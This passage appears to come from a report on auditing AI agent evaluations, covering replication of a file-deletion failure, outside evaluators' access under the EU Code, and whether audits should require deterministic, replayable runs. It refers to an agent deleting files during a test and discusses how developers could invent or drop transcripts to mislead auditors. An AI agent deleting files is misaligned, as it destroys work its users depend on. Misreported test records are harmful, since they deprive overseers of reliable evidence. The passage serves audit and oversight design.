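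A partial replication can also be worthwhile. Another 40 runs of task 7 would cost about a tenth as much as the full test. If the true deletion rate on that task is 15%, at least one of those runs would almost certainly include a deletion, and even at 3% the chance would be about 70%. A deletion would confirm that the problem exists, but the runs would not show that the other 19 tasks are free of it.

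Limited access is the hardest obstacle to remove, because the developer controls the model and much of the evidence. The EU Code requires companies to use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already found safe or the company can't find any after a proper search. Samwald and colleagues say evaluators need adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal calculations and a version with the fewest safeguards. They also ask for enough computing power to repeat runs, and consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

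Samwald and colleagues also require companies to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, after a model's release, to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for models similar to one already found safe applies here too. A company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Other teams can therefore attempt independent replications, but the company sets the criteria for choosing those teams.

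### Should audits require deterministic inference?

The EU Code doesn't require identical outputs, and the Network accepts that outputs vary. A stricter rule would require developers to run audited models in a deterministic mode, so that an auditor could replay any run.

The main benefit is that the auditor could check whether transcripts are genuine without repeating the whole test. Suppose a developer has invented 40 of 400 transcripts. An auditor who replays 20 at random has a nearly 90% chance of finding at least one of the invented ones. The auditor wouldn't need to rebuild the test environment, because the saved tool results can take its place.

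Replaying the submitted runs doesn't show whether the developer left others out. A developer could make 403 runs, discard the three with deletions and submit 400 genuine transcripts, all of which would replay perfectly. To prevent this, the auditor can choose the seeds in advance and require the result for every one. The auditor also has to control the computer that does the replay, or a dishonest developer could return the stored text instead of rerunning the agent.

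The first argument against such a rule is the loss of speed. At the largest slowdown Zhao and colleagues measured, 74%, the computing time for 400 ordinary runs would cover only 104 deterministic ones. If the behaviour appeared in none of the runs, the upper bound on its rate would be 2.9% with 104 runs, compared with 0.75% with 400. Newer methods lose less speed, but an audit of rare behaviour may still have to accept a less precise estimate so that its runs can be replayed.

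A deterministic mode may also use different software or a different number format from the service customers use, in which case the audit measures a slightly different system. And a regulator might mistake a perfect replay for proof that the measured rate is right, as in the example with 100 copies of one run.

These objections rule out requiring every run to be deterministic. An audit can estimate the rate from ordinary runs in the configuration customers use, and add a smaller set of deterministic runs with seeds the auditor chooses. The deterministic runs would be most useful after a serious failure. If the model in the file-deletion test had supported seeds, an auditor could have restored the agent to its state just before each of the three deletions, freed some disk space, and continued with many different seeds to see whether it still deleted the files.
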